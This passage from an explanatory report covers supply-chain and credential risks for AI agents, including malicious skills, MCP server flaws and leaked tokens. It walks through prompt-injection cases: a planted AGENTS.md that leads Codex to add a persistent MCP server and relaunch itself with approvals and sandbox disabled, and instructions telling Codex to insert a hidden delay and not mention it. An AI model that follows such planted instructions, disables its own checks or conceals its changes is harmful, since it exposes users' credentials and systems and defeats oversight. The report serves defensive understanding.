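Estimates of how many skills were malicious vary widely. Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 (12%) malicious, then raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. Bitdefender put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. Snyk (2026) found a critical security flaw in 13% of skills across several agents, but a flaw can be an honest mistake. Of the skills that Koc and colleagues collected on 31 May, the registry's automated review rated only 206 (0.3%) as malicious. They warn against treating this as the overall rate of malicious skills. The sample includes only skills that were public that day, not those the registry had already removed, and the review rated a further 38% as suspicious. The early figures are probably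 fairly accurate for a new marketplace under attack, but a poor guide to the odds that a skill installed today is malicious.

In a July 2026 campaign, an attacker published harmless skills and made them malicious after they had begun to collect installs. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account that copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July and placed it under a nearly identical name. By 5 July, exact copies of Paperclip's skills were on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 11 July, the attacker updated the skills with an installation guide that directed agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. On a Mac or Linux machine, that program checked 127 locations for keys, passwords and settings.

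The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Agents normally load skills in stages, so this arrangement looked like good practice. Some skills contained no harmful command at all and only referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide. The guide also called the attacker's version the only supported one and warned agents against the real package.

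The same attacker uploaded two infected packages to PyPI that month. Other people reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious, until Zenity contacted Vercel and GitHub, which removed them within 12 hours. Security companies have years of practice searching new packages for dangerous code, but the dangerous part of these skills was a page of English with a few commands in it.

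By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. That number is easy to misread:

- It adds up the installs of several skills from the same project. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 each. If the typical user installed six of them together, 1.7 million installs would mean about 280,000 installations of the set.
- Like the LiteLLM download figures, it counts installs and not people.
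- It includes the days when the skills were harmless.
- An install didn't by itself run the malware. The agent had to follow the guide or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip.
- Attackers can inflate such a counter. Zenity doesn't accuse this one of doing so, but the copied family already had a skill with 2,264 installs on the first day it appeared in the registry's records.

The counter also misses people who got the instructions from somewhere else, such as another project that had copied them. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and it could be far below 1.7 million. The count does show that the skills were prominent, and they reached eighth place on the registry's trending list the day they became malicious. Users who took popularity as a sign of quality were relying on popularity that the skills had gained partly while they were still clean.

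Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from anyone's computer. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users have to delete the skills themselves. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names reserved, apparently for later attacks.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

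Ruth's colleagues in software development use coding agents, which look for an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start. The file holds notes such as how to run a project's tests, and the agent is meant to follow them. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. An agent started in that folder read the file and tried to install function-color, a package already known to be malware. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran.

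Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever suggests that a website may have put it there, since a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose its name and contents. Modern operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it. A text file doesn't trigger that check, although an agent may act on it as if it were a program. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first.

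Forever then ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, using OpenAI's Codex. The attack worked in these steps:

1. The user starts Codex in Downloads, perhaps to tidy the folder, and Codex reads AGENTS.md before doing anything else.
2. Most of the file looks like routine engineering guidelines. A section near the end presents an extra installation as part of setting up the project's tools.
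3. Codex adds a new MCP server to its own settings file. The entry contains a command that installs function-color through a macOS system program, which keeps the installation outside Codex's control.
4. Codex starts a second copy of itself with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off.

The change in step 3 outlasts the session. Codex uses the same settings in every folder, so it would start the attacker's server again the next day in an unrelated project. Deleting AGENTS.md wouldn't stop this, because the entry would still be in the settings.

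Forever reports that the attack succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts with Codex. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless command that opened a calculator in most attempts, and ran the real package once. They tested Claude Code with a different attack, using their own instruction file to try to redirect the agent's traffic to a server they controlled. This attack leaked a login token in about half the attempts. Forever found Claude Code harder to fool, but the two success rates aren't directly comparable because the attacks were different.

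Both figures come from a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, as the German news site KIberblick points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), and nobody has checked them independently. Nobody has independently checked Forever's estimate that about half its customers run coding agents in Downloads either, though *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. The mechanism is more certain than the numbers, since it combines two features that browsers and agents have by design. A developer can avoid this route by never starting an agent in Downloads.

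Vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic could have their agents ask before trusting an instruction file in a new folder, or forbid them to edit their own settings. Developers could still use AGENTS.md in their projects after either change. Forever thinks there is nothing here for the vendors to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, but that view is too generous to them.

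OpenAI had already responded to a related attack in April. NVIDIA built a malicious library that checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md with instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the developer's program and not to mention it. OpenAI concluded that this added little risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, according to a summary on daily.dev. That is reasonable for NVIDIA's attack, since a malicious library that is already running could damage the program in other ways. It is much less convincing for the file in Downloads, where the attacker had no code running on the machine until the agent followed the instructions.

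## What flaws does an agent inherit from its vendors, and who has to fix them?

Suppliers can expose an agent to attack by mistake as well as on purpose. A flaw in a connector, hosting service or orchestration library can let an outsider run commands or steal customers' keys. Suppliers often disagree about who should fix such flaws, because many appear only when a developer combines two products that each work as intended.

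### A connector that ran a server's commands

In mid-2025, many host applications could use only MCP servers that ran on the same computer. The free connector mcp-remote gave them access to remote servers by running locally and relaying messages. Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all covered it in their guides. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed a flaw in the connector, catalogued as CVE-2025-6514, that let a remote server run commands on the user's computer.

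The fault was in the login procedure, which worked like this on Windows:

1. Ruth adds a server's address to her host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
2. mcp-remote contacts the server, which replies that she has to log in.
3. mcp-remote asks where the login page is, and the server sends an address.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in a browser. To do so, it passes the address to PowerShell, a program that runs commands, without checking that it is a web address.

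A malicious server could put commands inside the address, and PowerShell would run them. The attack happened during the connection, before the model called any tool and before Ruth typed a password. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs this way but had little control over what those programs did.

The attack worked only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked server, or if an attacker on the same local network altered unencrypted traffic. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and JFrog rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. The main maintainer, Glen Maddern, promptly fixed it in version 0.1.16, but that protected only people who updated. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that nobody was exploiting the flaw. CISA recorded this 24 minutes after the entry was published, so it is little evidence about what happened later.

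Other programs could make the same mistake. JFrog points out that Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Desktop had begun connecting to remote servers directly, so they have to open login pages too. The Model Context Protocol now requires hosts to reject login addresses that aren't web addresses and forbids them from opening any address through a command shell.

### A registry that exposed its customers

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers, so its customers don't have to run the servers themselves. In June 2025, GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found that anyone who submitted a server could take control of thousands of other servers hosted there.

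A developer submits a server as a GitHub repository with a short settings file, and Smithery builds it into a package it can run. One setting names the folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository. GitGuardian changed the setting to the folder one level up, which was the home folder of the account that ran the build. The build then gave GitGuardian's code access to everything in that folder, including a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers.

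The build system needed the token to log in to Fly.io's package store. But Fly.io used the same type of token for controlling machines, and this one permitted both. Its holder could run commands on 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found a customer's key for Brave's search service. An attacker could have collected keys from thousands of customers in the same way, or changed what the servers sent back to customers' agents. The mistake in the settings file would have exposed only one folder if the token had had narrower permissions.

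GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers didn't have to install anything, which is an advantage of hosted services over software like mcp-remote, but they also had no way to notice the problem or protect themselves from it.

### Routers that can rewrite a tool call

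Developers also call a model gateway such as LiteLLM a router. Companies use routers to switch between models or to get a single bill. Some run their own, while others pay an outside service.

Encryption protects traffic between the host and the router, and between the router and the model vendor, but the router itself has to decrypt it. If Ruth's employer used an outside router, the router's operator could read every prompt, just as the model vendor can, and could also change the model's replies. Suppose the model asks the host to file a hotel claim for €140. The router could replace this with a request to send last month's invoices to an outside address. The host normally couldn't detect the change, because model vendors' replies don't generally carry a signature it could check. As with the fake Postmark server, training the model wouldn't help, but Ruth's host could still stop the call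 if it limited where the mail tool may send messages.

An honest operator can also lose control of a router. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports a critical flaw in LiteLLM that let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway through its settings. LiteLLM has patched the flaw, which is separate from the hijacked releases of March 2026. At a company with hundreds of gateway accounts, one stolen login could have exposed everyone's traffic and the company's model keys.

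### Why servers are left open

MCP's login rules are still optional, so a server may accept calls from anyone, and an attacker may not need to exploit a flaw. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July, recommends the rules for servers that hosts reach over the web. A local server that the host starts should instead take its credentials from environment variables.

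The protocol makes authorization optional for good reasons. A server on Ruth's laptop may communicate only with the host that started it, and a public weather server has nothing to protect. The danger comes when a developer moves a local server onto a network so that colleagues can share it. Anyone who can reach the address may then be able to call its tools, and the protocol doesn't require the developer to add a login. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, lists network isolation failures as one of twelve threat categories.

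When a server uses authorization, the host must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not forward the tokens it receives to other services. The July specification also requires the host to verify the name of the login server that issued an approval, if the approval includes that name, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This makes it harder for a malicious login server to obtain an approval that a legitimate one issued.

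The rules on scopes are weaker. A server should tell the host which permissions a request needs, but if it doesn't, the host asks for every permission on the server's list. Model Context Protocol's rationale is that a general-purpose host rarely knows which permissions matter, and the user can decide on the consent screen. This is a lot to expect of Ruth, who would have to judge a list of technical permissions while trying to book a hotel.

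OX Security reported in April 2026 that more than 7,000 MCP servers were publicly accessible and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. The 7,000 figure is more useful, but it doesn't show how many of those servers lacked a login or gave access to anything valuable.

Zha and colleagues looked for flaws in the servers' code instead. They collected 10,121 MCP servers, with 90,200 tools, from GitHub and public marketplaces, and analysed copies of the code without contacting any live server. Their software, which combines a language model with conventional checks, produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, such as tools that could run an attacker's commands or read files they shouldn't. They then tried to reproduce 150 of the reported flaws, from 100 servers, in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124 (83%).

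If the other reports were equally accurate, roughly 22,000 of them would be real. That is only an estimate, and several reports can concern the same server. A flaw also does no harm if nobody uses the server, and some flaws matter only if an attacker can call the tool, either directly on an open server or by misleading an agent. Still, with a precision of 83%, flaws are almost certainly common in published servers.

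### Six mistakes in building a server

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, catalogue six mistakes that developers make when they build servers and connect them to agents:

- The developer puts a rule in a tool's description, such as "always send reports to this address", which makes tool poisoning easier.
- A sensitive argument, such as an email recipient or a web address, accepts any text.
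- The agent can pass what one tool reads, such as a confidential document, straight into another tool that sends messages.
- The developer filters text for hostile instructions but overlooks text inside images.
- The server keeps no record of the arguments it received, so nobody can reconstruct an attack afterwards.
- The server relies on the agent to behave and doesn't check risky requests itself.

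Hao and Tan built servers with these mistakes for handling email, processing documents and monitoring cryptocurrency. They attacked agents that used the servers and counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls confirmed the harm. Across 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% of attacks succeeded. Attacks hidden in images succeeded most often, at 38.7%, while attacks using poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 22.6% of the time.

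The researchers put the mistakes in these servers on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed on ordinary servers. The models were also old, and all came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two smaller ones). The more useful result is that Hao and Tan removed every problem their code checker had found by adding an average of 27 lines of code to each server. The additions were mainly lists of permitted recipients, checks on sensitive arguments and better logs.

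In one test, attackers hid their chosen destination for a message in an image. With the original server, the agent sent the message there in all five runs. The repaired server still processed the image and sent a message in all five runs, but never to the attackers. This kind of server-side check works even if the model follows the hidden instruction, because the server rejects the destination regardless of the model's request.

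The repairs didn't help every server. Attacks on the email server fell from 33.3% to zero and those on the cryptocurrency server from 75% to 50%, but attacks on the document server rose from 8.3% to 25%. Hao and Tan attribute the rise to changes in how the agent behaved, though with only 36 runs recorded for each job, chance could also explain much of it. Either way, a server that passes a code check still needs testing with an agent attached.

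### The dispute over starting local servers

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents, owned by IBM. Its settings page lets users add MCP servers, including local ones, which Langflow starts by running a command the user supplies. OX Security found that outsiders could also supply a command, because Langflow gave any visitor a session token without requiring a login. With the token, an attacker could register a server with a malicious start command and take over the machine.

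The attacker only needed network access to the installation. Langflow's developers intended it to run on a user's own computer, but OX found more than 915 installations on the public internet using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to contact the maintainers, who acknowledged it on 18 March. OX lists no fixed version. It advises operators of products without a fix to keep outside input away from them or switch them off.

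Langflow ran the attacker's command through MCP's official software development kit (SDK), the code that developers use to add MCP to their programs. For local servers, the SDK uses STDIO (standard input and output), in which the host starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it. The developer gives the SDK a command and its arguments, and the SDK runs them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

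In April 2026, OX called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP itself. It had found the same pattern in many products and had run commands on six live platforms. Its list of ten affected products shows three as patched, one as having issued a warning and the other six only as "reported". OX wanted Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the SDKs so that every product built on them would be safer. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, it made four proposals:

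1. Start servers only from a fixed manifest (a file that declares what a server runs), and never from a free-form command.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before they can use a command that varies.
4. Have marketplaces demand security manifests signed by developers whose identity they have verified.

Anthropic declined. According to OX, it considered STDIO's behaviour a secure default and thought developers should check what goes into the command. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic's only word on record is "expected", and that the company didn't answer a request for comment.

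The MCP project has since explained the reasoning more fully in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. The SDK doesn't protect a host from a local server, because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who wants to confine a local server has to set up the limits themselves. The policy also matters because the protocol is no longer Anthropic's alone. The company donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, a month before OX reported the Langflow flaw.

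Anthropic is right that the function's job is to start programs, and most programming languages have a similar function. The SDK also can't detect whether a command came from the developer's own code or from a stranger's web request. OX's own tests show that filtering commands is difficult too. Flowise, another agent builder, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. OX got past this in one step by using npx, a permitted program that can run other commands. That result counts against OX's second proposal and supports what VentureBeat considers Anthropic's strongest argument, that cleaning up commands would either break STDIO or move the attack one layer down.

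The "dangerous mode" proposal is better. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote servers on its settings page, but its back end still accepted local ones. OX ran commands on Letta's production machines by altering a request. Letta's developers seem not to have intended to allow local servers, so if the SDK had refused varying commands until they switched on a dangerous mode, OX's request would probably have failed. Langflow needed to require a login instead, because adding local servers was a feature there and its developers would have switched the mode on.

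OX's largest numbers, such as more than 150 million downloads, make the problem look bigger than it is, because a product that always starts the same server with a fixed command isn't open to this attack. The six live platforms and ten named products are better evidence. Calling STDIO itself a vulnerability goes too far, but OX's more than 30 disclosures about the same mistake are a good reason for the SDKs to make it harder to commit.

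Windsurf, a code editor on OX's list, had a different fault. Its agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. Hostile text from a website could make the agent add an entry, and Windsurf then ran the command in it without asking the user. This resembles the attack on Codex through the Downloads folder. The SDK's maintainers could do little about this fault, but Windsurf's developers could require approval before any new server starts.

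### Dividing up the work

The MCP documents and the cases above suggest the following division of responsibility:

| Party | What it should do | Where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the protocol and its SDKs | Fix flaws in the specification and official code, and make dangerous uses hard to choose by accident | Disputed for STDIO |
| Server author | Check tokens, recipients and file paths on the server | The mistakes in *MCP Pitfall Lab* |
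| Maker of the host application or connector | Check login addresses, show the full command before starting a new local server and ask for approval | mcp-remote, Windsurf |
| Hosting service | Keep customers' servers apart and give its build system narrow tokens | Smithery |
| Company that deploys the software | Install updates, require a login and keep private tools off the public internet | Public Langflow installations |

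Several parties can be at fault at once. Whoever put Langflow on the internet ignored its intended use, but its developers could have required a login from the start. Maintainers don't always accept that a flaw is theirs. Zha and colleagues reported one in a widely used server for browser automation and were told it was out of scope, but the behaviour was gone after a later patch.

A company can also become responsible for security work that it assumes somebody else is doing. Anthropic maintains a collection of example MCP servers, which its *Security Policy* describes as educational and not ready for production. If Ruth's employer runs one with real data, it has to secure that server itself.

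When someone reports a flaw in an official SDK, its maintainers check whether the SDKs for other programming languages share it. They then coordinate the fixes, because publishing one alone could show attackers how to exploit the SDKs that are still unpatched. No comparable arrangement covers the thousands of independent servers and connectors.

For most of these parties, the duties above are advice or conditions for following the MCP standard. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, has made some of these duties law. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The duty also covers flaws in third-party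 components, so a company that sells an agent containing a free connector can't leave the reporting to the connector's author. Broader requirements for secure design and updates apply from December 2027.

The Act treats open-source software more lightly. A volunteer who publishes a connector without any commercial activity generally has no duties. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but they don't face fines. The foundation that looks after MCP may well be a steward. IBM could have fuller duties for any commercial product that includes Langflow. A service that customers use only over the internet, such as Smithery's hosting, probably falls outside the Act unless it is part of a product its operator sells.

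The 24-hour deadline applies only once a manufacturer knows that someone is exploiting a flaw, not when researchers discover one. No attacks exploiting the mcp-remote or Smithery flaws were known when the flaws became public, so even under today's rules neither would have required an early warning at that point.

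## How do an agent's keys and tokens leak?

Most of the attackers described so far wanted credentials, and malware on a user's machine is only one way to get them. Copies of an agent's credentials build up in settings files, logs and the databases of companies the user may have forgotten about. Someone who finds a copy can often use it for months without accessing the agent.

### Where the copies are

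The host application typically reads API keys, such as the one for Ruth's expense service, from environment variables. Programs that the host starts normally inherit those variables unless the host removes them, so a small formatting tool that the agent runs could read the key too.

Many developers write keys into configuration files instead, because the host has to know which key to give each MCP server. The keys leak when developers upload a project to GitHub with the file still in it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The most common kinds it found were Google API keys and PostgreSQL connection strings, and a connection string usually contains a password. These leaks are partly due to popular setup guides, which often tell developers to paste keys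 into the files.

The number of working keys exposed this way today is probably well above 2,117. The count covers only public repositories, and GitGuardian found that internal repositories were about six times as likely to contain hardcoded secrets. MCP has also spread a lot since 2025. But the count doesn't show how much damage each key could do, and some may have given access only to a search service.

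A key can also end up in the prompt. Ruth might paste a password into the chat, or the agent might open a settings file that contains one while looking for the cause of an error. The agent could also find a password in her mail, since colleagues send them to each other. About 28% of the leaks GitGuardian studied began in collaboration and productivity tools. Once a key is in the prompt, the model's vendor receives it, and an injected instruction could get the model to include it in a tool call. The host can avoid much of this by adding the key to a tool call itself, after the model has requested the call. The model then never receives the key and can't reveal it, though an attacker who controls the model's choices can still make it use the key.

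Keys can leak through logs, which are easy to overlook. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway that could expose a caller's API key. If a guardrail, a check that a company adds to screen requests, returned the whole request, the gateway could log it with the key in plain text. Administrators could then read the key in the spending records, and so could anyone with access to the company's monitoring system. LiteLLM lists the bug's duration as unknown.

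An agent with long-term memory can keep a secret even longer. It might save Ruth's login for the expense portal as a useful fact and bring it back into the prompt months later, during an unrelated task. Deleting the original conversation might not delete the saved copy.

The largest collections of keys are in databases. A company that runs a model gateway may keep the keys for all its model providers in the gateway's database. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker read and change LiteLLM's database. Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that about 9.6%, or roughly 295, accepted the default master key or required no login.

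If Ruth connects her mail to an online agent service, that service stores her token in its own database. Her employer could inspect its own gateway, but here she has to trust a company she may know nothing about to protect the token.

### Why a second factor doesn't stop a stolen token

Ruth's mail account requires a password and a code from her phone. She enters both when she connects the agent, and the login server then issues a token. After that, the mail service checks the token and doesn't require the code again, so the agent can search her mail without her phone. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, so a thief who copies one can use it without Ruth's password or code.

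Changing the password may not help either. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that tokens granted to outside applications survive password changes and that companies rarely review them after the first approval. Ruth would have to withdraw the agent's access in her account settings, and she would first need a reason to suspect a problem. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, says in SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) that these tokens don't appear in login logs. An investigator would have to check separate records of each application's activity, which Google Workspace keeps for six months by default on many plans.

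Some services ask users to log in again before an especially dangerous action. GitHub asks this of the owners of an organisation's account, but not when the request uses the kind of token that attackers stole from LiteLLM in October 2026.

### The key LiteLLM forgot to revoke

The stolen token came from LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running agents in the cloud. The agents submit code to GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can review. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the company's own account of the attack:

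1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing the platform's administrative key in a public repository. The company noticed, deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking. Nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to take control of the platform and copied the GitHub token its agents used. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and had no scope limits.
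3. The attacker added code to internal repositories that made the build system send out its secrets. This produced the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, along with access to several other internal systems.
4. The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline build from a copy of LiteLLM under a lookalike name, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Branch protection, a GitHub setting that blocks unreviewed changes, rejected the attempt. The attacker overrode it with the owner's token.
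5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

Deleting the file in step 1 did little good because GitHub keeps old versions of a repository's files. The key stayed readable in the public history until 22 October. Jensen and Wang first wrote that the company had "force-pushed over" the mistake, which would have overwritten that part of the history. They have since corrected this, but some press reports still repeat it. Either way, revoking the key was the only safe response, since anyone could have copied it during the first three hours. LiteLLM's lapse is common. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026.

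After getting in, the attacker stole the engineers' tokens within about a minute on the evening of 10 October, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker deleted the records of the build jobs involved minutes later, then waited 11 days before attempting a release.

As another safeguard, LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, it had begun letting any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. Jensen and Wang think the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval requirement anyway, but doing so would have left more conspicuous traces.

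The token's excessive permissions did more damage than either of those lapses. The agents only had to submit pull requests, so LiteLLM could have given them a token limited to that job and to the repositories involved. The attacker might still have been able to steal something with such a token, because submitting code involves uploading it, and a build system may run uploaded code that can access secrets. But the attacker could not have used it to override the branch protection that had just blocked the malicious change.

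As in March, the malware used a .pth file to run whenever Python started. It searched most of the places where an agent system keeps secrets. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the security company SafeDep, it collected environment variables, passwords saved in browsers, server and cloud keys, tokens for AI development tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

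PyPI blocked the package at 13:23 UTC, an hour and 43 minutes after it appeared, but infected Docker images remained available for almost another hour. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). As with the March figures, this is not a count of victims, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

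Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were trying stolen keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz calls this pattern LLMjacking, in which criminals run models on someone else's account and the owner gets the bill. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that after the March attack, Wiz had seen thieves begin testing stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours. A company that read about the October attack the next morning and replaced its keys at once could already have been too late.

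### One click on "Allow All"

LiteLLM lost a token it stored itself. Vercel, the cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, had a security incident in April 2026 because of a token that another company held for a Vercel employee.

Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers store settings as environment variables, often including API keys and database passwords. Vercel (2026) confirms that a breach of its systems began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account (Google's mail and documents for companies), then the employee's Vercel account. The attacker used that access to enter Vercel's internal systems and decrypt customers' variables.

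Only variables not labelled "sensitive" were readable in this way. Vercel encrypted the others so that nobody could read them back, and in April it had no evidence that the attacker had obtained any of them. But according to Trend Micro, variables were non-sensitive by default at the time, so a developer who added a database password without changing the settings left it readable. Vercel says the breach affected a limited subset of customers, and it later found a small number of additional affected accounts. It has since announced stronger defaults.

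Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the company came to hold the token. In June 2025, it released a consumer office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss the permissions. The two companies' accounts are consistent, but each emphasizes the other company's role.

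In March, Context.ai stopped an intrusion into its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the product down. In April, after hearing from Vercel, it concluded that the intruder had "likely" also taken users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting the product down was too late to protect users whose tokens had already been taken. They needed to withdraw the access they had granted, but nobody told them to for about a month.

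The security company Hudson Rock found that password-stealing malware called Lumma had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (2026) presents this infection as a likely starting point for the breach. Trend Micro calls it "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's statement as one of its sources, but that statement doesn't mention an infection. The theory is plausible because the employee had sensitive access and the timing fits, but it is still an inference. Trend Micro also corrected the first version of its analysis, which dated the original compromise to June 2024 and gave the attackers' time inside as 22 months instead of about two.

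A Vercel customer said that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key, and that the key existed only in Vercel. If he is right, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before Vercel disclosed the incident. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the leak then. A forum post also offered Vercel's data for sale in the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters, but known members denied involvement, so there is even less support for the group's role.

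Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the incident a "double supply chain attack" because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. Those customers could have checked all their own suppliers without coming across Context.ai. Vercel warns them that deleting a project doesn't make its keys safe.

### The earlier theft from Salesloft Drift

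In August 2025, attackers exploited OAuth tokens held by Salesloft, which sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift held OAuth tokens for each client so that it could connect to the client's other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep customer records.

Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took clients' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from clients' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) stresses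 that they exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself, which received valid tokens and answered the requests.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims is probably between these figures, since some organisations on Google's list may have lost nothing and many companies don't announce thefts.

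The attackers searched the exported records for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Salesforce holds support cases, and people asking for technical help sometimes include a password in them. A client could therefore lose credentials it had never given to Drift, and attackers could use them to enter systems that weren't connected to Drift.

Clients also got incomplete information at first. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft initially indicated that clients who didn't use Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every client to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially stolen, including those for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. A client that followed the first advice could have left its other tokens active for eight more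 days.

The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August, but got into only a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for mailboxes that a client had specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't read anyone else's mail at the same company.

### What a narrower token changes for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's mailbox holds 40,000 messages, and 60 of them are travel confirmations in her "Travel" folder. Her agent needs those 60 to book hotels and file expenses. The table compares what a thief could do with a token for the whole mailbox and with a read-only token for that folder that expires after an hour.

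| | Token for everything | Token for one folder, one action and one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the thief can read | All 40,000, including contracts and salaries | The 60 in "Travel" |
| Sending mail as Ruth | Yes, to colleagues who trust her | No |
| Taking over her other accounts | Possible, by requesting password resets and reading the emails | Not for accounts whose reset emails go to the inbox |
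| Time available | Until someone withdraws access, if the thief also has the refresh token | An hour at most |

A thief with the narrow token can still see where Ruth will be and when. If a filter sorts everything from the travel website into "Travel", the thief could also use a password-reset email from that site to take over her travel account.

The time limit helps most against thieves who collect tokens and look at them later. In October, Wiz saw the first stolen AWS keys in use about four and a half hours after the malicious LiteLLM release. A one-hour token taken while the package was on PyPI would have expired by then. But thieves can automate their searches, and the October malware already requested its host machine's temporary credentials from cloud servers. Malware that stays on the machine can also steal the next token when it arrives.

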